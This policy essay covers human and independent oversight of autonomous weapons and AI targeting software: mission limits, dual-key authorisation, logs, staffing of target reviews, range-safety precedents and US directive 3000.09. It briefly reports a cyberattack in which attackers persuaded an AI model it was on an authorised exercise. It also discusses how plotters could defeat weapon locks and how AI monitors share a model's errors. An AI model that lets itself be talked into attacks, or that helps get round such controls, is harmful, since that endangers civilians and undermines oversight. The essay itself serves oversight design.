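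Requiring signatures on software updates is most likely to fail when the inspector is rushed. A unit facing a new kind of jamming will want its update immediately, and an inspector with two hours to read 200 pages will probably sign. An officer can also change a weapon's behaviour without new software, by loading a different target list or lowering the confidence level at which a drone attacks, so the files that contain these settings have to be signed too.

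### Limits on the mission

Commanders already set limits on subordinates they cannot watch. Western forces call this mission command. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad et al., 2026) describes it as leaders setting the intent, the desired outcomes and the acceptable risk, then trusting subordinates to carry out the mission. A commander can set similar limits on an autonomous weapon's area, time and target class, early enough for someone else to examine them. That person needs to know who lives in the area, what moves through it at that time, and what the weapon will do if it loses contact.

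In a detailed design by Blycha and colleagues, a planner writes the mission in the ordinary order format and pairs paragraphs of it with fixed rules. A chip aboard the vehicle tests each manoeuvre against those rules and blocks any that break them, with or without a radio link. If the link fails, the vehicle may act only within the limits in the plan. The worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone. Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper and have not tested the design on a weapon.

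Limits on area and time are much easier to enforce than limits on target class. A position sensor and a clock can enforce area and time without relying on the software that recognises targets, but a limit on target class depends on that software. If it labels a tractor as a howitzer, a rule of "only howitzers" will allow the attack. An overseer who consents to a target class is therefore trusting the test results from the acceptance stage.

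Area limits are also the most directly relevant to coups. Forethought suggests, more tentatively than its other ideas, that autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, so human troops would have to handle any human insurrection at home. Its later article adds geofencing, which confines a weapon to a mapped area, and a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command.

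An area limit fails if someone feeds the weapon a false position or signs a false map. A plotter with a workshop and a few weeks might replace the chip, just as someone with time and knowledge might have bypassed the early coded locks on nuclear bombs. The cap on each commander has to be low because a few battalions can be enough for a coup. Even with a low cap, several commanders can conspire.

### Approving or aborting an attack

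To approve an attack, the overseer needs to know what the target is, how good the evidence is apart from the software's label, and what has changed nearby since the commander planned the mission. Burak Oktenli, who studies the governance of autonomous systems, argues in writing for the Modern War Institute that the lock should sit outside the AI model, ideally in hardware. He cites a cyberattack disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers persuaded an AI model that it was running an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly 30 organisations. An enemy who can deceive a model in this way can also mislead it about what it is allowed to do.

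In Oktenli's design, a weapon pauses before a serious action and aborts if authorisation does not arrive in time. The human's role depends on the stakes. A drone might reposition itself freely, but need a person's approval to attack near protected civilian infrastructure. This prevents an attack from going ahead merely because nobody objected in time, but it also lets an enemy stop the attack by jamming the link. Checking each action separately can also miss a harmful sequence, because moving, scanning and opening a file may each look harmless.

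Multi-party authorisation is the lock that most resembles a dual key. Blycha and colleagues propose a version in which certain kinds of attack need several designated officers, each of whose systems releases a share of a credential. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard way to split such a secret. Suppose the secret is 7, which is where the line y = 7 + 3x crosses the y-axis. One officer holds the point (1, 10) and another holds (2, 13). Together they can draw the line and find the 7. Either officer alone learns nothing about the secret, because a line through a single point could cross the axis at any number. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock.

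How the ministry distributes the shares determines whether the overseer has a veto. If one army officer and one inspector must both agree, and each is reachable 90 per cent of the time, the unit can get an answer only 81 per cent of the time. Adding a second officer and a second inspector, and accepting any two of the four, would make an answer much more likely, but it would also let the two officers act without either inspector. The lock should require one person from each pair. At least one member of a given pair is reachable 99 per cent of the time, so the unit gets an answer 98 per cent of the time and the inspectorate keeps its veto. The second inspector adds very little if both inspectors depend on the same radio mast.

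A sensible rule is to require two people to approve an attack but let one person abort it. The overseer needs some sign that the mission is going wrong. Santoro thinks people are better at watching for odd patterns across many attacks than at overruling individual decisions under fire. Forethought wants a remote off-switch built from simple, fixed code, so that it works whatever the AI model does.

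Jamming can block a stop signal and leave the weapon running. If the weapon instead relies on a permission that lapses unless someone renews it, jamming can end the mission. A plotter can also use an off-switch in a coup. Forethought describes one who disables some of the army's machines and uses the rest, and a single switch for the whole army would make the first step easier. Each switch should therefore cover only one unit or one mission.

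### Examining the logs

After the mission, the overseer needs the sensor images, the model's version and settings, the limits in force, and the name of everyone who gave consent. A chained log makes tampering visible because each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so altering an entry breaks the match with the next. Someone who controls the only copy could still rebuild the whole chain, so the overseer has to receive the latest fingerprint regularly. Even an unaltered log can be too inaccurate or incomplete to be useful. If the software misidentifies a tractor as a howitzer, the log will record a howitzer, and a drone that explodes on its target destroys any data it has not already transmitted.

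Forethought proposes that American law should treat logs of government AI use as federal records, and that software should automatically flag suspicious activity to outsiders. Those outsiders might be congressional committees or a court like the one that reviews intelligence surveillance in secret under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Its 2025 proposals would also have the AI system itself alert independent people when someone asks it to help with a coup.

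With automatic reports, an inspector does not have to inform on his friends, but they are a poor defence against a fast coup because the committee might not receive the alert until the swarm is already over the capital. Somebody also has to define what counts as suspicious. A broad definition will produce too many reports of ordinary training exercises, but a plotter who knows the definition can avoid triggering a report if it is narrow. The reports are more useful against slower abuse, such as a unit that simulates using its weapons on domestic crowds month after month.

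### A swarm with six hours to fly

Suppose a drone company sends 40 armed drones to destroy artillery behind enemy lines between 18:00 and midnight. The company expects to lose radio contact with them for part of the evening. The day before, the captain and the inspector agree on the following limits.

| Decision | Limit agreed before launch | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Software | The version and settings the inspectorate has tested | Two signatures |
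| Area | A box 10 km by 8 km, except for a village and 500 metres around it | Position sensor and separate chip |
| Time | Search from 18:00, attack only from 20:00 | Clock on the same chip |
| Targets | Self-propelled guns, but not lorries | The recognition software |
| Number of attacks | 12 | Arming codes for only 12 of the 40 drones |
| Lost contact | Attacks may continue for 45 minutes, then the drones return | Permission that expires |

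By delaying the start of attacks, an overseer can reduce the expected harm to civilians without seeing a single target. Suppose 300 civilian vehicles cross the box during the six hours, 200 of them before 20:00, and the software mistakes one in 200 for a gun. On average, the drones would hit 1.5 civilian vehicles if they could attack throughout, and 0.5 if they could attack only after 20:00. But the delay also lets enemy guns fire for two hours without being attacked by the drones, and they may kill more people than the rule saves. The inspector and the captain can debate this trade-off the day before, using the traffic data.

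The outcome could be worse than these averages. The software may identify most vehicles reliably but mistake one common model of farm tractor for a gun every time. During harvest, the drones could then attack one tractor after another. The limit of 12 armed drones is crude, but it caps the damage even if everyone has misjudged the software.

At 21:10 two guns drive into the village, where the drones cannot follow, and survive. At 21:30 the captain asks to add fuel lorries to the target list, and the inspector can consider this because the link still works. At 22:00 the enemy starts jamming. The drones keep attacking guns for 45 minutes and then head home. An enemy who has learned this rule knows how long to jam, and the captain will want a longer period next time.

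The agreement cannot settle every decision in advance. A bus may stop beside a gun at 22:20, when nobody can reach the swarm. The plan could forbid attacks within 100 metres of anything that looks like a bus, but that only works if the software detects the bus. If the inspector thinks buses are likely and the software is poor at detecting them, his only real choices are to refuse the mission, shrink the box, or insist that the drones stop attacking as soon as they lose contact.

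### Advance directives, lawful machines and advisory models

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, calls an agreement of this kind an advance control directive. It is modelled on the advance care directive, in which a patient records what doctors should do once she can no longer decide. Commanders would prepare by rehearsing with the system, and simulations would slow down fast decisions enough for people to follow. Commanders could run a swarm through many risky situations and use the results to write guidance for its use.

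A second authority would fit this idea well, since an inspector can attend the rehearsals and countersign the directive. The comparison with a patient is a better argument for deciding early than for the decision itself, because a patient consents to what happens to her own body, while the people under a drone's flight path have not consented. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems are predictable enough for such a contract to satisfy law and ethics.

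Another proposal is to train the AI system to follow the law and refuse unlawful orders, as a conscientious soldier might. Forethought favours this but admits that basic questions remain open, such as which laws the system should follow and how it should judge whether an act would break them. If developers train it to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, those writers gain hidden power. If it predicts the rulings of a committee, the committee could stage a coup. Training it to follow only the text of the rules encourages people to search for loopholes. Forethought advises testing the rules and the systems on as many strange cases as possible.

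The South Korean crisis shows how hard the judgement can be. The constitution lets a president declare martial law in some circumstances, and the Constitutional Court took until April 2025 to rule on Yoon's declaration and remove him. A law-following drone would have had to judge the declaration for itself on the night it was made, perhaps with a false account of events from the people giving it orders.

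Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, object even to autonomous weapons that obey the law better than people do. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack legitimate targets but do not require them to. A soldier who sees a frightened enemy conscript washing in a river may lawfully shoot him or spare him. A weapon that followed the law perfectly could still use all the force the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky consider the freedom to hold back essential to human dignity in war.

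Training the weapon to refuse illegal orders is still a useful backup, because it works without a radio link and might stop a flagrantly illegal order, such as one to fire on a parliament. It is a poor substitute for a second authority, because whoever trains the weapon to obey its commander also decides when it should refuse him.

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes an architecture in which the model can only advise. Its output passes through a layer of rules owned by the state, then through human review. A separate authorisation layer stops any output from triggering an attack by itself. The state can keep the model at a fixed version, return to an earlier one or replace the model with another company's. Wei and Shu have not tested this conceptual design. It suits a decision-support system like Avengers, where people already choose the strikes,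 but not a drone that has to attack after losing contact.

Wei and Shu wrote after the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out in early 2026 over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. They want to stop a supplier from limiting what a state can do with its own forces. Forethought, by contrast, regards suppliers' terms as a useful check because a government cannot rewrite them alone, although it concedes in a later article that companies often cannot see how governments use their models. Wei and Shu's design would move a power to refuse from an outside company to the operator. It would create a second chain only if somebody outside the operating command controlled the authorisation layer.

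### Who should appoint the overseer

A dual-key system protects whoever appoints the second keyholder. If the president appoints the inspectors, generals cannot turn the swarm on him without his appointees' consent, but he can still turn it on parliament through a general and an inspector who both owe him their jobs. Political officers have served dictators in much the same way, by uncovering plots against them. If a ruler fears only his army, a second chain could therefore leave the country worse off by protecting him from it.

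In one version of Forethought's multi-party authorisation, large groups of weapons receive orders only after several senior officials approve them. A court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. Without the court, the officials may all answer to the same head of state. In that case, requiring several approvals protects against one rogue general, as the two-person rule protects against one rogue missile officer, but not against the head of state.

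No armed force appears to have tried different ways of appointing such an overseer, so the case for each depends on how the appointing body would probably behave. An overseer appointed by the executive would have security clearance, know the government's aims and answer quickly. This would suit ordinary missions abroad, where the main dangers are error and a reckless commander. But a president planning a coup would choose someone compliant, or dismiss anyone who objected. When President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea in December 2024, an overseer he had chosen would have been under heavy pressure to consent.

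The legislature has the strongest reason to resist a president's coup, because it is often the target. The South Korean opposition held a majority in the assembly, and an inspector answerable to that majority would almost certainly have refused, though he would have needed to work somewhere the troops could not easily reach. South Korea is a favorable example, however. A legislature controlled by the president's party may appoint a loyalist, and an opposition majority might use its veto to obstruct a lawful war. Forethought wants representatives of all the major parties to receive information about military AI, which makes it harder for one party to hide an abuse but does not settle whose refusal is binding.

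Judges often serve longer than politicians and have more practice at refusing governments. A court could reasonably decide whether to lift the ban on using autonomous weapons at home, because that question is rare and mainly legal. But a court is poorly suited to setting the limits of a mission planned for the next day. Judges know little about drones, and in a secret emergency hearing they may have only the government's account of the facts. They can also defer to the government on security, and in many countries politicians choose the judges.

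An inspector should be able to veto orders but not give them. An inspector with only a veto cannot send drones to the palace, but a committee whose rulings every weapon obeyed could take over the state. Even the veto needs limits, since an inspector allied with plotters could use it to keep loyal units grounded. Dismissal needs as much care as appointment. If removing an inspector required the legislature's consent, a president could not simply replace the inspector during a coup.

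It is probably best to have different institutions appoint the second authority at different control points. An inspectorate in the defence ministry could agree limits on missions abroad, with copies of its logs going to a committee that includes opposition members. Lifting the ban on domestic use could require separate consent from a court and from an officer appointed by the legislature. A ruler would then have to control several institutions to use the weapons against his own country.

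Some rulers control every institution that could hold a key, including the parliament and the courts, and so would hold every key themselves. This is a reason to take seriously Forethought's other version of distributed control, in which many junior officers each command a small group of autonomous weapons and senior commanders can use the weapons only through those officers. This arrangement is slower, and the officers may well obey, but the ruler would still have to find enough of them willing to launch.

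## Whether human overseers can keep up during operations

The captain and the inspector can settle a great deal the day before a mission. But targeting software keeps recommending targets during the fighting, and somebody has to check them. The minimum number of people on duty is

recommendations per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

Suppose a headquarters' software recommends 120 targets an hour. At five minutes each, reviewing them takes 600 minutes of work, so keeping up requires ten people. At 20 seconds each, it takes 40 minutes, and one person can do it. Adding a second chain of authority that reviews every target separately doubles the number of reviewers needed.

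| Time per review | On duty, one chain | On duty, two chains | Total staff for two chains, day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 10 | 20 | 84 |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 2 | 10 |

The last column assumes everyone works 40 hours a week, so each post needs 4.2 people. It also assumes that recommendations arrive at a steady rate. If the rate doubles for half an hour during an enemy attack, ten reviewers fall 60 targets behind, and because they can only just handle the normal rate, they never catch up. Twelve reviewers fall 48 behind and need two hours to clear the backlog. Under that pressure, many reviewers would probably start shortening their reviews.

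In five minutes, a reviewer can read the intelligence summary, look at the imagery and its date, compare the location with the no-strike list, and see whether a second source supports the first. She cannot order new imagery or find out how reliable an informant is. In 20 seconds, she can confirm that the picture roughly matches the description and that nothing obvious, such as a red cross on the roof, rules out an attack, but she has no time to test the reasons for thinking the target is military.

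More time does not always make up for poor information. Military Times recounts how Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk in 2004, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He made eye contact with one, saw panic and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Ellison needed only moments because he could see the man's face. A reviewer with five minutes but only a blurred video might have approved the attack.

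A second chain can use fewer people by reviewing only the targets the first has approved. If the commander's reviewers reject a quarter of the 120 targets, the overseers need eight people instead of ten. But each approved target then takes at least ten minutes, because the two reviews happen one after the other. The overseers could instead review one target in ten, which needs only one person. This might reveal that the software keeps mistaking tractors for guns, but the overseers couldn't veto the targets they didn't review.

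Extra staff let a force check more targets an hour, but they do not make each check faster. Ukraine's Octopus interceptors have to attack within fractions of a second, so no number of reviewers could approve each interception. By contrast, Avengers' maximum of 12,000 enemy assets a week comes to about 71 an hour, which six reviewers per chain could just cover at five minutes each. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted analysts will approve recommendations they cannot meaningfully re-evaluate. That could easily happen in an understaffed headquarters, but a national army could assign enough reviewers to prevent it.

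### Gaza, Iran and Ukraine

The best-known allegations of hurried reviews come from the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed anonymous military sources in 2023 and 2024. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) summarises their account, in which automated systems including Habsora (the Gospel) reportedly raised target production from 50 a year to 100 a day. One source compared the work to a factory and said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated.

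Another system, Lavender, reportedly marked individuals as suspected militants and was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. A source said they normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to confirm that the person was male. This check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had never belonged to an armed group.

The Israeli military disputes this account. In a statement that the Guardian published in April 2024, it denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Amoroso and colleagues conclude that the reported practice violated the duty to take precautions in attack. This conclusion is reasonable if the sources' accounts are accurate and typical,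 but outsiders cannot easily check this.

Amoroso and colleagues also distinguish two causes of time pressure. Sometimes the situation imposes it, as when a nuclear missile will land in under 30 minutes. In Gaza, according to the sources, it came from superiors who wanted people to keep up with the software. A rough calculation gives the sources' account some support. At 100 targets a day, five-minute reviews would take one person a little over eight hours, and hour-long reviews would need only 13 people working eight-hour shifts. The comparison is rough because the 20-second figure is for Lavender, which may have produced names much faster than 100 a day.

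A second chain could help with this kind of pressure, because a commander cannot set quotas for people who work for someone else. It could not give overseers more time to decide how to respond to an incoming missile.

In the 2026 war with Iran, American forces reportedly used the Maven Smart System, which finds possible targets in drone footage and other intelligence, with Anthropic's language model Claude embedded in it. A policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites press reports that AI helped produce targets faster, but it is much less clear how carefully people checked them. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, argue that American and Israeli operators have formal power to approve or veto every AI-generated target, but work under arrangements that make real control improbable.

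The most serious allegation about AI in that war concerns the Tomahawk strike on the school in Minab. Küsters and Conradie think it increasingly certain that Claude, as part of Maven, identified the school as a target. They cite only a Substack post and a Guardian article whose headline suggests that AI was not the main problem, and this evidence is too weak for such confidence. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school. In September the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

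At the congressional hearing that month, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon was verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. The law requires the Pentagon to report civilian casualties to Congress every year, but not to say whether AI contributed to them. Without that information, nobody outside the Pentagon can tell whether faster targeting has led to more mistakes.

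In Ukraine, jamming often limits human control as much as the number of targets does. According to The Cipher Brief, most systems there still have an operator in or on the loop, and use autonomy for narrower tasks such as navigating through jamming or guiding a drone in the last stage of an attack. Usually, an operator marks a target on the video and the software steers the drone towards it. The drone continues even if the radio link fails, so the operator may be unable to call off the attack. Ukraine's use of such drones is well established, but there are few reliable public figures on how often the software guides them to the wrong object.

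There appears to be no public evidence that an independent overseer approved AI-generated targets one by one in any of these wars. The reported reviewers in Gaza belonged to the Israeli military's own targeting division. Israeli military lawyers advise on operations, but it is not publicly known whether a lawyer saw each target. American military lawyers normally review planned strikes, but nobody has published an account of their role in the AI-assisted strikes on Iran. In Ukraine, the people known to check Avengers' output are analysts and commanders.

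### When the link fails

A remote overseer depends on two links, one to the unit and another from the unit to its weapon. If the enemy jams either, the overseer's consent may not reach the weapon. The force therefore has to decide beforehand whether the weapon will wait for his key or carry his permission with it. A weapon that waits is useless whenever the enemy has a working jammer. Giving permission in advance means the overseer consents before anyone knows exactly what the weapon will find. Posting him beside the captain removes the need for the first link, but the enemy can still jam the link to the weapon.

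Americans for Responsible Innovation considers lost communications the strongest military case for autonomy, since a weapon that can't act alone may be useless without a link. But a mistake is also hardest to stop when the link is lost. Burak Oktenli describes a similar problem in weapons that remain in contact. If a system acts before its supervisor can intervene, he argues in a Modern War Institute article, it has in practice acted without authority, although the commander still answers for the result.

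Permission given in advance becomes less reliable as time passes. Suppose the overseer approves an attack on a gun in an empty farmyard, where civilians arrive at random, about once every two hours on average. The chance that someone has arrived since he last saw the yard is 1 − e^(−t/T), where t is the time since then and T is the average gap between arrivals. That chance is about 0.3 per cent after 20 seconds, 4 per cent after five minutes and 22 per cent after half an hour.

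Last-stage guidance therefore gives up fairly little human control, provided the software stays on the target the operator marked. A drone that spends an hour searching for its own targets after losing contact is much harder to oversee, because the overseer has never seen the target.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and exemptions for urgent defence. Five seconds may be enough for someone already watching the weapon to stop it, but it is far too short to check the intelligence. If the link to the weapon has failed, the delay achieves nothing unless the weapon also needs human approval before it attacks.

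### The officer who can destroy a rocket

The closest working precedent for an overseer who can stop a weapon in flight comes from American rocket ranges. An officer who works for the range, not the launch team, watches the flight and can destroy the rocket by radio if it endangers the public. Colonel Pat Youngson, safety chief of the unit that runs the Cape Canaveral range, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo* that when a rocket went the wrong way, the people at the console "would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket".

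The rules come from Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the Space Force that operates the country's two main launch ranges, in Florida and California. The officer's screen shows where the rocket would come down if its engines stopped at that moment. It also shows destruct lines, which are set far enough from the areas the range protects that the wreckage would fall short of them. If the predicted point of impact is going to cross a destruct line, the officer may end the flight.

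The officer may also destroy a rocket that is flying erratically, even if it has not crossed a line. Before launch, analysts calculate the earliest moment at which the rocket could endanger anyone outside the safe area, assuming it heads in the worst possible direction. If tracking fails and no sensor has found the rocket by then, the officer may destroy it.

The National Academies' *Streamlining Space Launch Range Safety* (2000) found that none of the 4,600 launches at the two ranges over 50 years had killed or seriously injured a launch site worker or a member of the public. The underlying rate of such accidents was therefore probably below one in 1,500 launches. This record is not due to the officers alone, because the rockets fly out over the ocean and the ranges clear people from the danger areas.

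The officer had some advantages that the drone company's inspector would lack. The range's tracking system must not have any single fault that could make a straying rocket look normal, whereas the inspector may share a screen with the operator he is checking. The officer usually had one rocket to watch, and had to judge where it would fall rather than whether the people below were soldiers. Destroying a sound rocket by mistake wasted a lot of money but was unlikely to kill anyone, so the officer could act even when unsure.

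The officer was less independent of the government than of a private launch company. When the Space Force buys a launch, the office managing the purchase and the unit running the range both answer to the head of Space Systems Command. The range commander can also waive mandatory safety requirements for these launches.

Even this job was becoming difficult to staff. In *Human Systems Integration (HSI) for Safety-Critical Range Operations at Wallops Flight Facility*, Null, Daiker and colleagues (2019) studied NASA's range in Virginia. The range had lost one of its five safety console positions and expected launches to rise from about five a year to nearly 20. Safety staff often had only seconds to act. They could monitor up to 24 voice channels and had to switch some displays by hand during critical moments. One workstation had as many as four keyboards and mice, with no reliable way to tell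 which system each controlled.

### Handing the key to a computer

On 19 February 2017, a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to fly from the Space Force's ranges (which the Air Force then ran) with a computer that could decide to destroy it. Raub explains in *New flight termination system improves launch tempo* that the onboard system uses GPS and other data to detect whether the rocket is leaving its course, and destroys the rocket if it cannot correct itself. Because the system decides on board, hills, distance and a weak radio signal no longer matter.

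In November 2019, General John Raymond issued a memorandum requiring companies using the two ranges to adopt automatic systems by 1 October 2025, according to Defense Daily. NASA's range at Wallops and some other military ranges did not have to comply, and Null and colleagues expected them to keep destruct systems under human command.

The main reasons for the change were speed and cost. Herman, in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, mentions ageing equipment and a shrinking staff handling as many launches as before or more. A launch with a human on the key involved about 16 range systems, while an automatic one needed about five. Space Systems Command expected to free 13 people once every company had switched. General Stephen Purdy, who ran the Florida range, recalled that it had once been known for saying no, which he said was workable when it launched only four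 or five rockets a year.

The safety office kept much of its authority. For government and test launches, it supplies the data file with the mission rules and the conditions for destroying the rocket. A government representative monitors the onboard system until liftoff and can call for a hold. The office leaves decisions during the flight to the computer, and afterward the launch team must give the office the data it recorded.

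Area limits like the one the captain and the inspector agreed for the swarm could be enforced the same way. Like the rocket's computer, the chip enforcing them would mainly need data on its own location. It could also stop the drone in uncertain cases, because losing a drone usually does less harm than a wrongful attack, although that may not be true when soldiers are relying on the drone.

The precedent gives much less support for letting a computer consent to attacks on the overseer's behalf, because the computer would have to judge who or what the target was, and its mistakes could kill people.

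The transfer also shows that overseers can lose their role even when they have clear authority and an excellent record, as range officers did. The Space Force took them out of the decision in flight because they slowed down launches. An inspectorate over drones would probably come under the same pressure within months. It should decide early which of its rules it can write into software and which need a person's judgement, before a commander in a hurry makes that choice.

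### AI assistants for the overseer

Overseers might keep up with targeting software by using AI themselves. Suppose the software makes 120 recommendations an hour, and an AI assistant reads them all and passes the 12 most doubtful to a person, who spends five minutes on each. The second chain then needs one reviewer on duty instead of ten. But no person reviews the other 108, and the benefit shrinks if the unit responds by proposing more targets.

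Suppose 2 per cent of the recommendations are bad, which is about 58 a day. If ten human reviewers checked every recommendation and missed 5 per cent of the bad ones, about three a day would get through. An assistant that failed to pass on 20 per cent of the bad ones would let through about 12 a day, before counting the reviewer's own mistakes. That is much worse than ten careful reviewers would do, but it may well be better than one person would do spending 20 seconds on each target.

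The assistant is far less useful if it runs on the same model as the targeting software, because it will tend to repeat that model's errors. At THERP's high level of dependence, the assistant would miss 60 per cent of the bad targets instead of 20, and about 35 of the 58 each day would get through. At complete dependence, it would miss all 58. If the reports about Maven are right, an American inspectorate that used Claude to review Maven's recommendations might be reviewing them with the same model that Maven uses.

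An enemy could exploit this, because a decoy that deceives one copy of a model will probably deceive another. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the September hearing that small changes in the input can greatly change the output of statistical AI. Two copies given slightly different inputs may therefore sometimes disagree. That would be a good reason to delay an attack, although agreement between the copies would be poor evidence that the target was valid.

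Using a model from another company should reduce the overlap, and so should using different evidence. If the targeting software has analyzed a drone's video, the overseer's assistant could use radar or a more recent satellite image.

The overseer also has to spend time checking the assistant. Amoroso and colleagues raise this problem in discussing early warning of a nuclear attack. AI might detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so the leaders would have to verify the warning, which could use up all the time they had gained. A drone company's inspector would have a similar problem if his assistant gave each target only a score, since he would have to repeat the review to find out what was wrong. If it also showed him the website of a school at the target's address, he could check the objection in seconds.

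No published study appears to have tested an AI assistant for an independent overseer of targeting, so the size of these effects is unknown. Until someone measures them, letting an assistant delay a target would be safer than letting it approve one.

Assistants look most promising for work that can be done before the fighting starts. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. In Minab, a wall had separated the school from the naval compound for about a decade, and the school had its own website. An assistant could compare every fixed site on a target list with recent images and public websites, then pass the mismatches to a person. If the list had 5,000 sites and the assistant flagged 3 per cent of them, five reviewers could spend an hour on each of the 150 files and finish in four days. Someone would still need to check, under pressure,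 any target that first appears an hour before the strike.

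## Who holds these powers now

The United States, the United Kingdom and China are not publicly known to have anyone like the drone company's inspector, whose consent the unit needs before each launch and whom its commander cannot dismiss. American officials approve types of weapon before units receive them. In Britain, senior officers answer for how their own organisations use AI. Every company in the Chinese army has a second authority, whatever its weapons, but that authority exists to keep the army loyal to the party.

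### Three signatures for an American weapon

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires three officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs three approvals again before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Any one of the three officials can veto the weapon at each stage.

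At the development stage, the officials check that the design leaves commanders and operators appropriate judgment over the use of force and accounts for the risk to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its operators intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. Before fielding, the officials look at test results from realistic conditions, the operators' training and a completed legal review. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour.

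If an American company wanted to send out the swarm of 40 drones described earlier, the swarm would count as an autonomous weapon under the directive and would need all the approvals. The drones would search a box for any self-propelled gun, not attack particular guns that operators had picked out, and the directive does not count a type of target as a "specific target group".

The captain's request at 21:30 to add fuel lorries would be harder to classify. An approval lapses if the weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change beyond what the officials reviewed. The captain could probably add lorries if the officials had approved attacks on military vehicles in general, but he might need three new signatures from Washington if they had approved attacks on guns alone. The directive makes combatant commanders responsible for using weapons as approved,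 so someone on the operational side would probably be the first to judge whether a change requires new approval.

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the three signatures, and neither do some defensive weapons that attack objects, not people, under an operator's supervision. An interceptor like Ukraine's Octopus would probably be exempt if it were guarding an American base and an operator could halt it. The exemption is sensible because there is so little time to stop an incoming drone.

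The directive also covers only weapon systems. It therefore seems to exclude software like Maven, which recommends targets to a person, although such software may influence many more attacks than any single autonomous weapon. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill that would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it should be treated as a weapon system.

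The reviewing officials' vetoes are considerably weaker than they look, because any of these officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the review for urgent military need. If the Vice Chairman refused to approve a weapon, an under secretary who wanted it could try to get around him by requesting a waiver.

The reviewers are outside the operational command. But the under secretaries work for the Secretary of Defense, who is also directly above the combatant commanders, and the Vice Chairman has little independence from him either. One of the three signatories is Elbridge Colby, the policy chief, who told the Inspector General that civilian-harm policy should reflect the current leadership's priorities. He may well refuse a weapon that doesn't work, but he seems less likely to refuse one that the Secretary badly wants.

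Congress is the only body outside the executive branch that examines this process. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and report every year until the end of 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Lawmakers can question the department about this information, but they can block a particular weapon only by passing a law or withholding money. The public learns less than Congress does. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as largely unforthcoming about which weapons the review has covered, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the three officials has ever refused approval.

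### The 90-day rewrite

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a new version without publishing it. The law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change, so members of Congress may know more than the public does. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so part of the policy may never become public.

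It is therefore too early to describe what the revision changes, but the memorandum indicates that the White House wants faster adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It keeps commanders responsible for the lawful use of AI, orders new methods of testing, and calls for systems that people can monitor and correct. Nothing in the public text creates an overseer who reports outside the chain of command, and the memorandum's praise for an "unbroken" chain suggests that the White House has little interest in creating one.

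Gallego (2026), a US senator, asked the Pentagon in June how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting software from causing attacks on American troops. He also worried that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that led an ally to close its bases or airspace to American forces. He suggested that ninety days was too short to analyse such risks. The criticism is fair, but the previous version of the directive was already more than three years old. The annual review could let the Pentagon correct a bad rule sooner.

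On 28 September, Hegseth signed a separate memo that shows more clearly how the department now treats officials who can refuse requests. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarises the memo, which covers weapons that shoot down drones. An official who rejects a request for such a weapon must sign an explanation, and the request then goes to a joint task force. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. If the approving office has not answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office.

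There is a good argument for these rules. Troops without a counter-drone weapon may die while a distant office considers the paperwork, and some of the delays come from different services repeating the same safety review. A written reason for refusing a request also makes it easier to fix what is wrong with it. But refusing now takes more effort than approving, and people checking AI suggestions tend to let more errors through when correcting them is extra work. An official with 20 requests waiting could clear them fastest by approving them all. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so some details may have changed. The memo did not change the rules on when troops may fire these weapons.

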